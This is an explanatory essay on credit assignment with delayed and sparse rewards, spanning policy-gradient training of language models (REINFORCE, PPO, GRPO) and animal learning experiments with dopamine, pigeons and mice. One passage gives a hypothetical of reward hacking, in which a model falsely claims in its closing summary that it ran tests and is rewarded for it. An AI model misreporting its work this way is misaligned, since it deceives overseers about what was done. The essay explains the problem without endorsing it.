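# How late and infrequent feedback shapes what a learner learns

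## Rewards, credit assignment and what it means to strengthen a computation

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what came before a high score and less likely to repeat what came before a low one. The score can come from a person, a test or the environment. A rat that presses a lever for food learns this way, and so does a language model trained by marking its answers to mathematics problems. Nobody shows either learner what it should have done, so each has only the score to learn from.

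A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a language model, the policy is the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the last action. A *step* is one decision within an episode, such as a token, a message or a call to an outside tool. The *reward* is the number the learner receives as feedback, and the *overseer* is the person, model or test that assigns it.

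Most episodes contain many steps and few rewards, so a learning method needs a way to determine how much each earlier step contributed to a later result. This problem is called *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli et al., 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a won game among the many decisions that went into it. The survey defines credit as the influence of an action on an outcome and gives the example of a task in which the opening move alone decides the result. Later moves have no effect on the result, even when they are part of a perfect run, so a learner can master the task without working out which of its moves mattered.

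The survey also describes a trade-off. Measures of true causal influence hold up when circumstances change, but they are very hard to learn from experience. The average reward that follows an action is much easier to learn, but it is only a statistical association and can mislead when the environment changes. The methods that train today's language models use measures much closer to average reward than to causal influence.

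### Delay, sparsity and coverage

Feedback can fall short in several ways that people tend to run together.

*Delay* is the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the judgement of it. If a gardener makes one cut to a pear tree in January and finds out in September whether it was a good one, the delay is eight months.

*Sparsity* is the number of steps that share a single judgement. Suppose a machine marks a pupil's forty-question test and prints only the total, 27. Even if the total arrives immediately, the pupil cannot tell from it which thirteen answers were wrong.

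*Coverage* is the fraction of episodes that the overseer examines, or the fraction of bad actions that the overseer catches. An inspector who boards one tram in twenty checks each passenger individually and on the spot, but misses all the fare-dodgers on the other nineteen.

The remedies also differ. The pupil needs forty marks instead of one, and the tram company needs more inspectors. Faster marking or quicker inspectors would not help. In machine learning, an *outcome reward* is one score for the end result of an episode, and a *process reward* is a score for an individual step. Moving from outcome to process rewards reduces sparsity but need not change delay or coverage, since an overseer can mark every step of an episode a month late, or mark every step of only one episode in a thousand.

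### The policy-gradient update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the rule that, with refinements, still trains language models. At the end of each episode:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × sum over steps of the gradient of log π(action | situation)

Here π(action | situation) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient of its logarithm has one entry per weight, which measures how much a small increase in that weight would have raised the log probability of that action. Adding this gradient to the weights makes the action more likely next time, and subtracting it makes the action less likely. The learning rate is a small positive number that keeps each change small. The baseline is the expected reward, and reward minus baseline is the *advantage*,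 which measures how much better than expected the episode turned out. The update makes everything the learner did in the episode more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Williams's simplest case is a single unit that either fires or stays silent. If it fires three times in ten on average, the gradient for the weight that sets its overall tendency to fire is 0.7 when it fires and −0.3 when it stays silent. For the same reward, the rarer action therefore moves the weight further. Three gradients of 0.7 and seven of −0.3 add up to zero, so the weight changes on average only if the reward differs between firing and staying silent.

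Williams proved that the update, averaged over many episodes, points in the direction that increases expected reward fastest, even when episodes have many steps and a single reward at the end. The update from any one episode is a very crude estimate of that direction.

The crudeness comes from using one multiplier for every step, which follows from how the gradient is derived. The probability of a whole episode is the probability of the first action, times the probability that the world responds as it did, times the probability of the second action, and so on. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the world's responses do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient, leaving one term per action. The reward is for the whole episode and multiplies the entire sum, so the terms for a brilliant step and a blunder in the same successful episode are multiplied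 by the same reward. Lambert works through this derivation for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Williams found the many-step version especially slow in simulations, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times.

When rewards arrive during an episode, some of them can be left out when crediting an action. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a teaching course on reinforcement learning, proves that an action needs no credit for rewards that came before it, because the terms linking the two average to zero. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, since that reward follows every action.

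The formula is written in terms of actions, but the update changes weights, most of which lie deep inside the network. Williams showed that if a network uses chance only at its output, and everything before that is deterministic, backpropagation gives the gradient for every weight by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers. This applies to a language model because it computes the probabilities of the next token deterministically, then draws a token at random. For example, a model might have an internal calculation that recognises a quadratic equation and makes the words "complete the square" more likely. If the episode scores well, the update strengthens the recognition as well as the words. It leaves unchanged any weight that did not affect the probability of any action.

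When an episode scores well, the update increases the influence of the computations that made its actions more probable. This is what it means, mechanically, for a reward to strengthen a computation. The update from a single episode does this whether or not a computation contributed to the good score. Whether it contributed matters only across many episodes. The update formula has no term for wanting the reward, but researchers disagree about whether models trained this way come to pursue it.

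### Baselines, value functions and GRPO

Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. If a model passes nine times in ten, another pass provides little new information, and a baseline of 0.9 shrinks the resulting update to a tenth of its size without the baseline.

A *value function* is a more refined baseline. It predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation partway through an episode. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a variant of which trained the first ChatGPT, uses a second network called a critic to make this prediction at every token, so each token can have its own advantage.

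*Discounting* multiplies a reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for every step between it and the action. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its original value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.00004. Lambert notes that language-model training usually does no discounting (a factor of 1), so the reward counts as much for the first token of an answer as for the last.

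Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the laboratory that introduced GRPO, a critic is typically as large as the model being trained, so omitting it considerably reduces the memory and computation needed for training. GRPO samples several attempts at one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and assigns the result to every token in that attempt.

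Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving rare successes a large weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong marking, each correct attempt gets a weight equal to the square root of the number of wrong attempts divided by the number of correct ones. With sixteen attempts, that weight is 1 if eight are correct and nearly 3.9 if only one is. Every token in the lone success gets this larger weight, including tokens that had nothing to do with succeeding, and a lone success also provides the least evidence about which tokens those were. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all the attempts pass or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. Some researchers have proposed leaving out the division, but Lambert observes that this weakens the signal from hard problems that the model has only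 just begun to solve.

A model trained with one reward per episode learns from little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that it gets roughly one bit per episode, compared with roughly one bit per token when a model learns by imitating text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million episodes and so received about 5.3 million bits, which is fewer than the number of weights in even a small add-on to a modern model. DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard competition problems average about 23,000 tokens, according to Zhang (2026) in *From Reasoning to Agentic*. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that a model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives one bit of feedback.

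Yet training on a single score per episode works, and quickly. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reports strong gains in as few as ten updates and offers an explanation, labelled as speculative. On this account, predicting text supplies many bits, nearly all of them irrelevant to whether the task succeeds, while the few bits in the reward concern what the trainers care about. A model that has already read much of the internet needs only a small adjustment in the right direction. In support of this account, training a model to imitate its own successful episodes does worse than training on the single score, even though imitation supplies a signal at every token and should win easily if bits per token were what counted. The account also implies that a score per episode can improve what a model can nearly do already but could not teach it language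 from scratch.

### What averages out and what does not

Suppose a model can make two choices in each episode, and it makes each one half the time, independently of the other. One choice is useful and raises the pass rate from 0.4 to 0.6. The other does nothing. After 100 episodes, about 50 contain the useless choice and 50 do not. The pass rates in these two groups will typically differ by about 0.1 through luck alone, so the useless choice appears to have an effect half as large as the useful one's real effect of 0.2. About one time in thirteen, the useless choice will look better than the useful one. After 10,000 episodes, the difference due to luck shrinks to about 0.01, a twentieth of the real effect, and the useless choice will almost never look better.

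Sparse feedback makes the early stage much worse. If each episode contains a hundred useless choices instead of one, and they all share the same score, then after 100 episodes two or three of them will appear, by luck, to help at least as much as the choice that really helps.

The effects of these accidents also stay in the weights. If the probabilities stay at one half, the baseline is 0.5 and we ignore the learning rate, each episode raises the weight behind the useful choice by 0.05 on average and moves the weight behind the useless choice up or down by 0.25 at random. Over 100 episodes, the useful weight rises by 5 on average, while the useless one typically drifts by about 2.5. Over 10,000 episodes, the average rise is 500 and the typical drift is about 25, so the drift has grown tenfold while the rise has grown a hundredfold.

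The average push on a useless action is zero for the same reason that the firing unit's gradients cancelled. The probabilities of all possible actions in a situation must sum to one, so if the learner pushes up each action by the same advantage whenever it occurs, the pushes cancel on average. Lambert uses this identity to show that a baseline does not change the average push, because any number that does not depend on the action drops out. The reward does not depend on a useless action either, so it drops out too.

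The cancellation holds within each context, so it applies even when a phrase correlates with high scores across the whole training set. Suppose a model writes "this is straightforward" mainly on easy problems, where its scores are high. The update depends on how the phrase affects the score compared with what else the model might have written at the same point in the same problem. The phrase makes no difference to the score there, so the coincidence adds noise to the updates but doesn't make the phrase more likely on average.

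Noise can still have a permanent effect if learning stops while the noise is large. Williams discusses a very simple learner of this family with only two actions. Its average movement is always towards the better action, but it always ends up choosing one action exclusively, and there is some chance that it settles on the worse one. Once it stops trying an action, it gets no more evidence about that action. Williams conjectured that more elaborate versions behave similarly, with a risk that is typically small.

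Practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO also depart from the basic formula by *clipping* their updates, which means they stop raising an action's probability once it has grown by more than a set proportion. With a cap of 20 per cent, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in one round, but from 0.01 only to 0.012. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over the effect of clipping. One group of researchers reported striking gains on mathematics problems after training Qwen-Math models on purely random rewards, which should produce only noise under the basic formula. They attributed the gains to clipping, which could favour whatever the model already tended to do. Another group attributed them to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. The claim that coincidence adds only noise is therefore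 exact for the basic update but somewhat less certain for the algorithms in use.

More data does not solve the problem, however, when the same computation causes both useful and useless behaviour. For example, a model might have a computation that amounts to being thorough, which leads it both to recheck its arithmetic, which raises the pass rate, and to restate the question at length, which does not. Successful episodes strengthen this computation because of the rechecking, and the restating increases too. As before, the restating itself contributes nothing to the update on average, but the update still changes the weights it depends on. This is more certain to happen with ten thousand episodes than with a hundred.

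More data also doesn't help when a step raises the score without raising true quality. Suppose the overseer reads only a closing summary, in which the model falsely claims that it ran the tests. If the claim raises the score, its effect on the reward is real, so the update strengthens it just as it strengthens the rechecking. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. Millidge concludes more generally that more computing power or data can deal with variance but not with bias. However, Millidge's optimism about the single score assumes a perfectly specified reward, and the reward here is not perfectly specified.

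### Fading traces and stored episodes

Delayed rewards create a problem for brains that computers don't have. *Solving the Credit Assignment Problem With the Prefrontal Cortex* (Stolyarova, 2018) describes how the events at synapses (the connections between nerve cells) that produce an action last milliseconds, while the reward may come seconds later, after the activity has ended. Part of the solution is an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent activity that leaves the synapse open to change for a short time. The trace can take the form of a raised calcium level in the receiving cell. If dopamine arrives before the trace has faded, it can still alter the connections that took part. Experiments on mice have measured how long this window lasts.

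When a reward takes longer to arrive, the brain can also learn from intermediate steps. Steps that reliably lead to reward acquire value of their own and can then reinforce the steps before them, which divides one long wait into several short ones. These learned values are the biological counterpart of a value function.

A fading trace gives more credit to recent events. Stolyarova points out that when many irrelevant stimuli surround a choice, a non-specific reward signal can reinforce cues that merely occurred close to the reward. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, seems to give brains some protection against this error. Monkeys with damage to it could no longer link a reward to the choice that had earned it, and instead credited choices that were recent or frequent.

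A training system does not need a trace that fades. Williams called the gradient term in the update the "characteristic eligibility", and noted that a learner could keep a single running total of it for each weight, adding to it during the episode without any decay and multiplying it by the reward at the end. Modern systems can instead store the whole text of the episode and compute the gradient afterwards. Either way, the first and last tokens get the same multiplier. If the weights have not changed in the meantime, a score that arrives after a month produces the same update as one that arrives after a second.

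Late feedback still causes problems for a machine. The most obvious is that the machine keeps behaving the same way until it is corrected. If an agent handles a thousand requests a day and receives its first grades after a week, it will have handled seven thousand requests before the first correction takes effect.

The weights have also usually changed by the time a late score arrives. The update is correct for *on-policy* data, meaning behaviour produced by the current version of the model, but a late score concerns the behaviour of an earlier version. Trainers can correct for this by reweighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but these ratios compound over a long episode. A difference of one per cent per token, always in the same direction, multiplies to a factor of about 21,000 over a thousand tokens. Clipping limits the ratios but reintroduces some bias.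 Lambert adds that the problem arises even without a slow grader, when the machines that generate episodes run on slightly older weights than the machines that train on them. The amount of staleness that training can tolerate seems to depend on the kind of learner. Millidge recalls that older game-playing systems learned well from stored episodes of almost any age, whereas language-model training can stall or collapse because of moderate staleness or even tiny numerical mismatches between the two sets of machines.

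The remaining drawback of later feedback is that it usually covers more steps. A learner judged only at the end of a long task gets feedback that is infrequent as well as late. Zhang describes an agent that makes one wrong tool call at its third turn and then acts correctly for dozens more. The task fails, and a single score penalizes the dozens of correct actions as much as the mistake. By July 2026, Zhang had counted 56 methods for dividing a score among the steps that share it.

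## Mice whose movements trigger dopamine

A mouse exploring an empty box turns, rears, pauses and changes direction in quick succession. If a burst of dopamine follows one of these movements, the mouse's brain has to strengthen that movement rather than the ones just before or after it, without the stored record a computer could consult. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) made the mice's movements trigger the dopamine to find out how mice do this.

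### One movement

The experimenters put a light-sensitive protein into the dopamine neurons of fifteen mice, so that laser light from an optical fibre made these neurons fire. The neurons were in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that responds strongly to unexpected rewards. Ten control mice wore the same equipment, but their neurons carried only a fluorescent protein and did not react to the light.

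Each mouse also wore a wireless motion sensor weighing about 1.8 grams on its head. The mouse first wandered around a box for 75 minutes with the laser off. An algorithm then cut the recording into 300-millisecond slices and sorted them into groups of similar movements, without human labels. It found about 34 groups per mouse, and the experimenters treated each group as one action. They also calculated how closely each action resembled every other.

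For each mouse, the researchers chose one vigorous action as the target. A computer compared each new segment of movement with a list of that mouse's actions and triggered a laser within 55 milliseconds when the target occurred. The laser pulsed for 600 milliseconds, releasing dopamine much as a drop of sugar water does in a hungry mouse. The mouse had no lever to find and nothing to eat, and it could perform the action anywhere in the box. This is close to the easiest possible case of credit assignment, because the computer examined everything the mouse did and evaluated each action separately, with almost no delay.

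Even so, the dopamine at first reinforced many actions besides the target. After only 10 to 15 stimulations, the mice performed the target significantly more often. Similar actions also became more common, although they did not trigger the laser, and very different actions became rarer. With more stimulation, many of the moderately similar actions became less common again, and late in training the mice mainly performed the target. The control mice showed none of these changes.

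Tang and colleagues found that the computer mistook a similar action for the target only about once in 98,000 triggers, which is too rare to explain the early pattern. They suggest that the cause is in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine and helps to select actions. Similar movements activate overlapping groups of neurons there, so dopamine that arrives after one movement also strengthens connections used for the others. The language model whose rechecking also made it wordier had the same problem. The mice could eventually separate the target from similar movements, presumably because the overlap was only partial and the similar movements did not trigger dopamine themselves.

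Timing mattered as well as similarity. The experimenters identified which switches from one action to another had tended to happen just before, during and just after the target action before training began. Early in training, the switches from the 1.2 seconds before the laser came on became more frequent, as did those that coincided with it, but those that usually came afterwards did not. An action's similarity to the target and its usual distance in time from it together predicted changes in its frequency better than either did alone. The mice therefore began by repeating some movements that had come shortly before the dopamine but had not triggered it.

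Thirteen of the fifteen mice went on to a second target action, chosen to be quite unlike the first. They learned it in the same way, broadly and then more narrowly, while the first action fell back to its original frequency. The experimenters then fired the laser at random moments, at the same average rate as before. The second action became less frequent, then recovered when the laser followed it again.

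### Two movements in order

In the next experiment, fifteen untrained mice had to perform one action, T1, and later another, T2. The laser came on at T2, however long ago T1 had been and whatever the mouse had done in between. The feedback was as prompt as before for T2 but late for T1, and it also followed everything the mouse had done in the gap. The experimenters chose pairs of actions that the mice naturally performed between 2 and 10 seconds apart.

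Fourteen of the fifteen mice learned the sequence, and those whose two actions naturally fell closer together in time needed fewer sessions. Among the seven slowest, performance tended to jump in the sessions when the typical gap between the actions dropped below 2 to 4 seconds. Neither the similarity of the two actions nor how often a mouse performed the sequence at the start explained the difference in learning speed. The difference also remained when the experimenters compared mice after equal numbers of stimulations, so it was not simply a result of fast learners getting more dopamine.

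The slow learners refined T2 first. They stopped performing other actions that resembled T2 while they were still performing ones that resembled T1. They refined T1 only after the gap had shrunk.

A simplified example shows how credit can move backwards in this way. Suppose a mouse performs T2 at random moments, once every eight seconds on average, so the next T2 comes about eight seconds after a T1. By the time the dopamine arrives, the trace that T1 left in the brain has almost vanished. The dopamine strengthens T2 and whatever else the mouse did in the last second or two, so T2 becomes more common. Once the mouse performs T2 every two seconds on average, the wait after T1 is also about two seconds, even though the mouse has not yet learned anything about T1. Some of T1's trace now lasts until the dopamine arrives, which strengthens T1 and movements that resemble it. Those similar movements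 don't set up the next reward, so further training makes them less common.

The order of events in the slow learners fits this account. T1 first became more likely in the seconds before the dopamine, while the mice still performed it imprecisely. The mice then began to perform T1 soon after a stimulation, which suggests that they had begun to restart the sequence deliberately rather than by chance.

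Rats learning to press two levers in sequence show a similar order, crediting the press nearest the food first. Favila, Gurney and Overton (2023), in *The NK1 antagonist L-733,060 facilitates sequence learning*, reproduced this in a computer model. In the model, each action has a trace that jumps to 1 when the rat performs the action and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step until the rat performs it again. The model updates each action by the surprise in the reward multiplied by the action's current trace. If the trace disappears after one step, only the last press gets credit. If it never shrinks, every press gets the same credit, as every token does when a language model receives one score for a whole answer.

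Tang and colleagues caution that an empty box offers a mouse far less variety than its natural surroundings, and that stimulation of a different strength or length might change both the window and the speed of learning.

### The trace in the synapse

The behaviour of these mice matches what earlier experiments had found in single connections between neurons. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, describe the process with two equations, which in words are:

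change in trace per second = joint activity of the two neurons − trace ÷ τ

change in connection strength per second = trace × dopamine signal

In the first equation, a connection gains a trace when its sending and receiving neurons are active together, and the trace then fades at a rate set by the constant τ. If τ is one second, 37 per cent of the trace remains after one second, 14 per cent after two and 2 per cent after four. In the second equation, the dopamine signal serves as the advantage, since it is the reward minus the expected reward. It reaches many connections at once, and the traces determine which of them it changes.

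Yagishita and colleagues, in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), measured how long the trace lasts. They studied spines, the tiny bumps on a receiving neuron that grow as a connection gets stronger. At a single spine, they released glutamate, the chemical the sending neuron normally releases, and made the receiving neuron fire three times immediately afterwards. They repeated this ten times in about a second and triggered a burst of dopamine at varying delays. After fifteen rounds, the spine had grown only if the dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. Dopamine a second before the glutamate had no effect, which fits how Tang's mice did not repeat what they had done after the laser.

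The upper limit depends on how fast the cell clears away a messenger molecule called cyclic AMP. Dopamine raises the level of cyclic AMP, which activates an enzyme that the spine needs to grow. In the thin outer branches of these neurons, other enzymes break cyclic AMP down so quickly that it activates the growth enzyme only when the dopamine arrives within the window.

These measurements came from slices of brain tissue, but Yamaguchi, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *A behavioural correlate of the synaptic eligibility trace in the nucleus accumbens*, found nearly the same limit in living mice. They played a half-second tone and put a drop of sweetened water into the mouse's mouth. The mice learned to lick when they heard the tone if the water came up to one second after the tone began, but not if it came two seconds after, even with 180 pairings. There were only 5 to 11 mice at each delay.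 The limit stayed the same when the experimenters replaced the tone with weak stimulation of nerve fibres leading into the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the spine experiments took place, so slow hearing did not cause it.

A trace of about a second suits learning simple actions. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk, misses twice and succeeds on the third try. Each attempt takes about a second. If the trace lasted a tenth of a second, it would be gone before the milk arrived and the baby would learn nothing. If it lasted much longer than a second, the two misses would get almost as much credit as the success. Traces last longer in other parts of the brain, from 5 to 10 seconds in the cortex to at least a minute in the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

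### How animals learn from later rewards

Animals can nevertheless learn from rewards that come much more than two seconds after an action. They learn less the later the reward comes, a decline psychologists call the *delay-of-reinforcement gradient*. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* (Tripp and Wickens, 2024) puts its half-life at tens of seconds for natural rewards without added cues. With a half-life of twenty seconds, a reward that came thirty seconds late would have about a third of the effect of an immediate one, whereas a trace with a τ of one second would by then have shrunk to less than a trillionth of its initial size.

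In an experiment in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2025), rats had to lick a water spout twenty times to get food, which arrived thirty seconds after the twentieth lick. Each rat had a partner that received food at the same moments whatever it did. After fifteen sessions, the first group licked about forty times a minute and their partners about ten. Both groups got the same food at the same times, so the difference must come from the link between licking and food.

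Cues that have become rewarding can explain much of the timing gap between synapses and behaviour. Dopamine neurons at first respond to an unexpected reward, such as a sip of juice. If a tone regularly comes before the juice, their response gradually moves from the juice to the tone. The same can happen when a rat presses a lever, hears a click straight away and gets food twenty seconds later. Once the click has come to predict food, it triggers dopamine release as soon as the rat has pressed, well within the window for strengthening the connections behind the press.

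According to Tripp and Wickens, the animal's own action or the passing of time can serve as a cue when there is no obvious one. They also note that when no cues fill the delay and the reward is direct stimulation of the brain's dopamine neurons, waiting as little as one second weakens learning. That may be why the gap between T1 and T2 mattered so much for Tang's mice, whose reward was also direct stimulation, delivered by a laser.

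This explanation leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the animal must still learn that the click predicts food twenty seconds later. Yamaguchi and colleagues mention some ways a brain might do this. Several events in a row could build up a longer trace than one brief tone does, the slower traces in the cortex could contribute, or neurons could keep firing, holding the event in working memory until the reward arrives.

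### Pigeons fed on a timer

If a brain credits whatever came shortly before a reward, it should make mistakes when rewards arrive regardless of behaviour. The psychologist B. F. Skinner reported such mistakes in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food every fifteen seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight developed a distinct ritual. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

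Skinner attributed the rituals to accidental reinforcement. A bird happens to be doing something when food appears, so it repeats that action and is then more likely to be doing it when food next appears. Short intervals should work best, because a longer wait gives the bird time to repeat the ritual without reward. Food every fifteen seconds was much more effective than food every minute. But once a bird had learned a ritual, it could persist through long intervals and was very hard to eliminate. One bird that had learned to hop from side to side made more than 10,000 further hops after the food stopped. Skinner never gave up the finding, and wrote in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated it many times, often in lectures.

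Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, ran a similar procedure and kept much fuller records. Four pigeons received food either every twelve seconds or at irregular intervals averaging about eight, again regardless of what they did. An observer recorded sixteen kinds of behaviour and when each occurred. Just after a meal the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or pecked the floor, though this varied a good deal between birds. These *interim activities* rarely coincided with food, so accidental reinforcement could hardly explain them. The *terminal response* began later in the interval and continued until the food arrived. In all four birds it eventually became pecking at the wall around the food opening.

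The way the pecking began also counts against Skinner's explanation. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else, and they were most often doing this when the food came. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened this habit further, but the birds abruptly switched to pecking. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, after about 450 food deliveries, without having pecked in any earlier session.

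Staddon and Simmelhag noted that food naturally makes pigeons peck, and that the time when food is due may come to do the same, much as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. They did not think this explained every case, because one bird's terminal response, until the feeding schedule changed, was to keep its head in the opening. They proposed more broadly, by analogy with natural selection, that the situation and the animal's evolutionary history supply a limited set of behaviours, and reward selects among them.

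Later work supports the idea of a limited set but casts doubt on the pecking. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) ran nine experiments for *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* and saw no pecking at the wall in the first. Nearly all their pigeons walked away from the food hopper after eating, then came back and bobbed, stepped and bumped along the wall beside it. The experimenters also trained two birds to turn in circles and two to peck, then switched to food on a timer. The trained behaviour faded and the wall routine replaced it. In another test, four birds lost their food if they stayed near the hopper. All four still developed the routine, but it later declined in three, so real consequences had some effect. When the hopper was in the middle of the floor, the birds circled it instead, much as pigeons do when they search the ground for grain.

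People do not seem especially prone to accidental reinforcement either, at least in the laboratory. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes a study in which twenty students could pull three levers while rewards arrived on a timer. Only three developed a consistent superstition. The review adds that studies of people are hard to interpret because people invent rules for themselves and then follow them.

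The dispute continues. López-Tolsa and Pellón argue that closeness in time is enough for a reward to strengthen a behaviour, including many activities that others regard as instinctive. For example, rats that get food at intervals usually drink soon after eating. When experimenters made water available only in the last thirty seconds of a two-minute wait for food, the rats drank then instead, though less. On this view, instincts make some behaviours more likely at certain moments, and reward can strengthen those that occur close to it.

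Tang's mice are relevant to this dispute because their reward was a laser that triggered dopamine, rather than food, which can set off foraging. Movements that happened to precede the laser did become more common, which is the kind of accidental reinforcement Skinner had in mind. But the target movement triggered dopamine every time, and the mice gradually settled on it. Skinner's pigeons had no target movement to find, because nothing they did affected when the food came.

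## Rare and late rewards in mice, rats and people

Skinner's pigeons could tell when food was due only from the passing of time. When a tone comes shortly before each reward, an animal can learn to expect the reward when it hears the tone. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that mice learn about the same amount in an hour even when they get ten times as many pairings of tone and reward. Most theories treat each pairing as one lesson, and so predict that mice given more pairings would learn far more.

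### Ten times fewer rewards

The experimenters held thirsty mice still in front of a spout, played a quarter-second tone and released a drop of sugar water one second after the tone ended. The mice got the drop without having to do anything, but once they had learned what the tone meant, they licked before the drop arrived. Nineteen mice waited about a minute between trials and received 50 drops in a daily session of about an hour. Another nineteen waited about ten minutes between trials and received six drops.

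The mice with one-minute gaps needed 94 pairings on average before they licked when they heard the tone, and two of them never learned. The mice with ten-minute gaps needed about nine. Both groups took roughly an hour and a half of training, so giving mice about ten times as many pairings in that time did not make them learn sooner.

Dopamine release followed the same pattern. An optical sensor measured it in the nucleus accumbens of five mice trained with one-minute gaps and seven trained with ten-minute gaps. The tone began to trigger dopamine release after an average of 36 pairings in the first group and 3.6 in the second. In both groups, this happened well before the licking started.

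Groups of six mice with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds between rewards needed about 176 and 17 pairings, respectively. Across these four schedules, the amount learned per reward was almost proportional to the time between rewards. The rule did not hold for five mice with a gap of an hour, which needed 3.6 pairings rather than the 1.3 that proportionality predicted. It did hold for mice that learned to fear a tone before a mild shock, which needed a third as many shocks when the shocks came a third as often.

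The interval from tone to sugar was the same in every group and fell within the seconds-long window for strengthening synapses. The experiment therefore varied how often rewards came, but not how long after the tone they came.

A longer gap changes several things, which the experimenters tested separately. Eighteen mice with one-minute gaps received only six drops a day, like the ten-minute group, and still learned slowly, so having fewer drops per day does not explain the difference. Six more stayed in the apparatus for 55 minutes after their six drops, and they also learned slowly. Another six had ten-minute gaps during which a different, unrewarded tone sounded about once a minute. They learned after nine pairings, as quickly as mice with silent gaps. The last six received two drops of chocolate milk during each ten-minute gap and learned after 12 pairings, fewer than the roughly 27 expected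 from the overall rate of rewards. The time between rewards of the same kind therefore seems to matter most.

In these schedules, a longer time between rewards also meant a longer time between tones. To separate the two, the experimenters played the tone every minute but left out some of the rewards. When sugar followed half the tones, eight of ten mice learned, after an average of 45 rewards, about half the usual number. When sugar followed only one tone in ten, the tone began to trigger dopamine after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed with ten-minute gaps. But mice licked less when rewards were uncertain. By the end of training, those rewarded half the time licked at less than half the usual rate, although the tone triggered as much dopamine in them as in mice rewarded every time.

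These mice learned to predict a reward, which is easier than learning which action earns one. Burke and colleagues suggest that skills may still need repetition because they require fine distinctions between sounds or movements.

### Learning backwards from the reward

The laboratory had already proposed a model that predicts this result, called *adjusted net contingency for causal relations* (ANCCR). In this model, a reward prompts the animal to search its memory for possible causes. If a tone came before most rewards, and more often than its general frequency would explain, the tone is a good candidate. Bayes' rule then converts this backward-looking estimate into a prediction:

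probability of reward after a tone = probability that a tone came before a reward × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of tones)

Suppose a tone comes before every reward, but tones are twice as common as rewards. The probability that a tone came before a given reward is 1, and the ratio of the reward rate to the tone rate is one half. Multiplying the two shows that half the tones lead to a reward.

The backward-looking estimate can change only when a reward arrives, while the ratio of rates changes continuously. To be consistent, both should cover the same stretch of the past, because the world may have changed in the meantime. If that stretch is an hour, each reward should count for about a sixtieth of the estimate when the hour contains sixty rewards, and about a sixth when it contains six. The amount learned per reward is therefore proportional to the time between rewards.

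In temporal-difference learning, the standard theory of what dopamine does, the animal keeps a running prediction of future reward, called a value function. At each moment it compares its previous prediction with the reward it has just received plus its new prediction, then corrects the previous prediction by some fraction of the difference. In this theory, dopamine signals the difference. The theory doesn't link the size of the fraction to the time between rewards. Burke, Jeong and colleagues (2023) simulated a temporal-difference model in *Few-shot learning*, an earlier version of the work, and the model needed about 92 pairings whether the gap was one minute or ten.

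In the 2026 comparison, a temporal-difference model matched the mice's behaviour fairly closely once the experimenters scaled its learning rate by the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues object that nothing in the theory justifies this adjustment. They also found that the tone began to trigger dopamine in the mice long before a missing reward caused a dip. In the mice rewarded half the time, the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials and the dip after about 107. Standard temporal-difference models predict that the two develop together.

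Qian, Burrell and colleagues had meanwhile found a case that ANCCR predicts incorrectly, reported in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). They taught mice that one odour led to water three times in four, then gave the mice extra water between these trials. One group got the extra water without warning, and another got it after a different odour. The extra water made the first group lick less at the original odour and greatly reduced their dopamine response to it. In the second group, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell only slightly.

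ANCCR predicts about the same drop in both cases, because the original odour and the water are equally frequent in both. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the difference.

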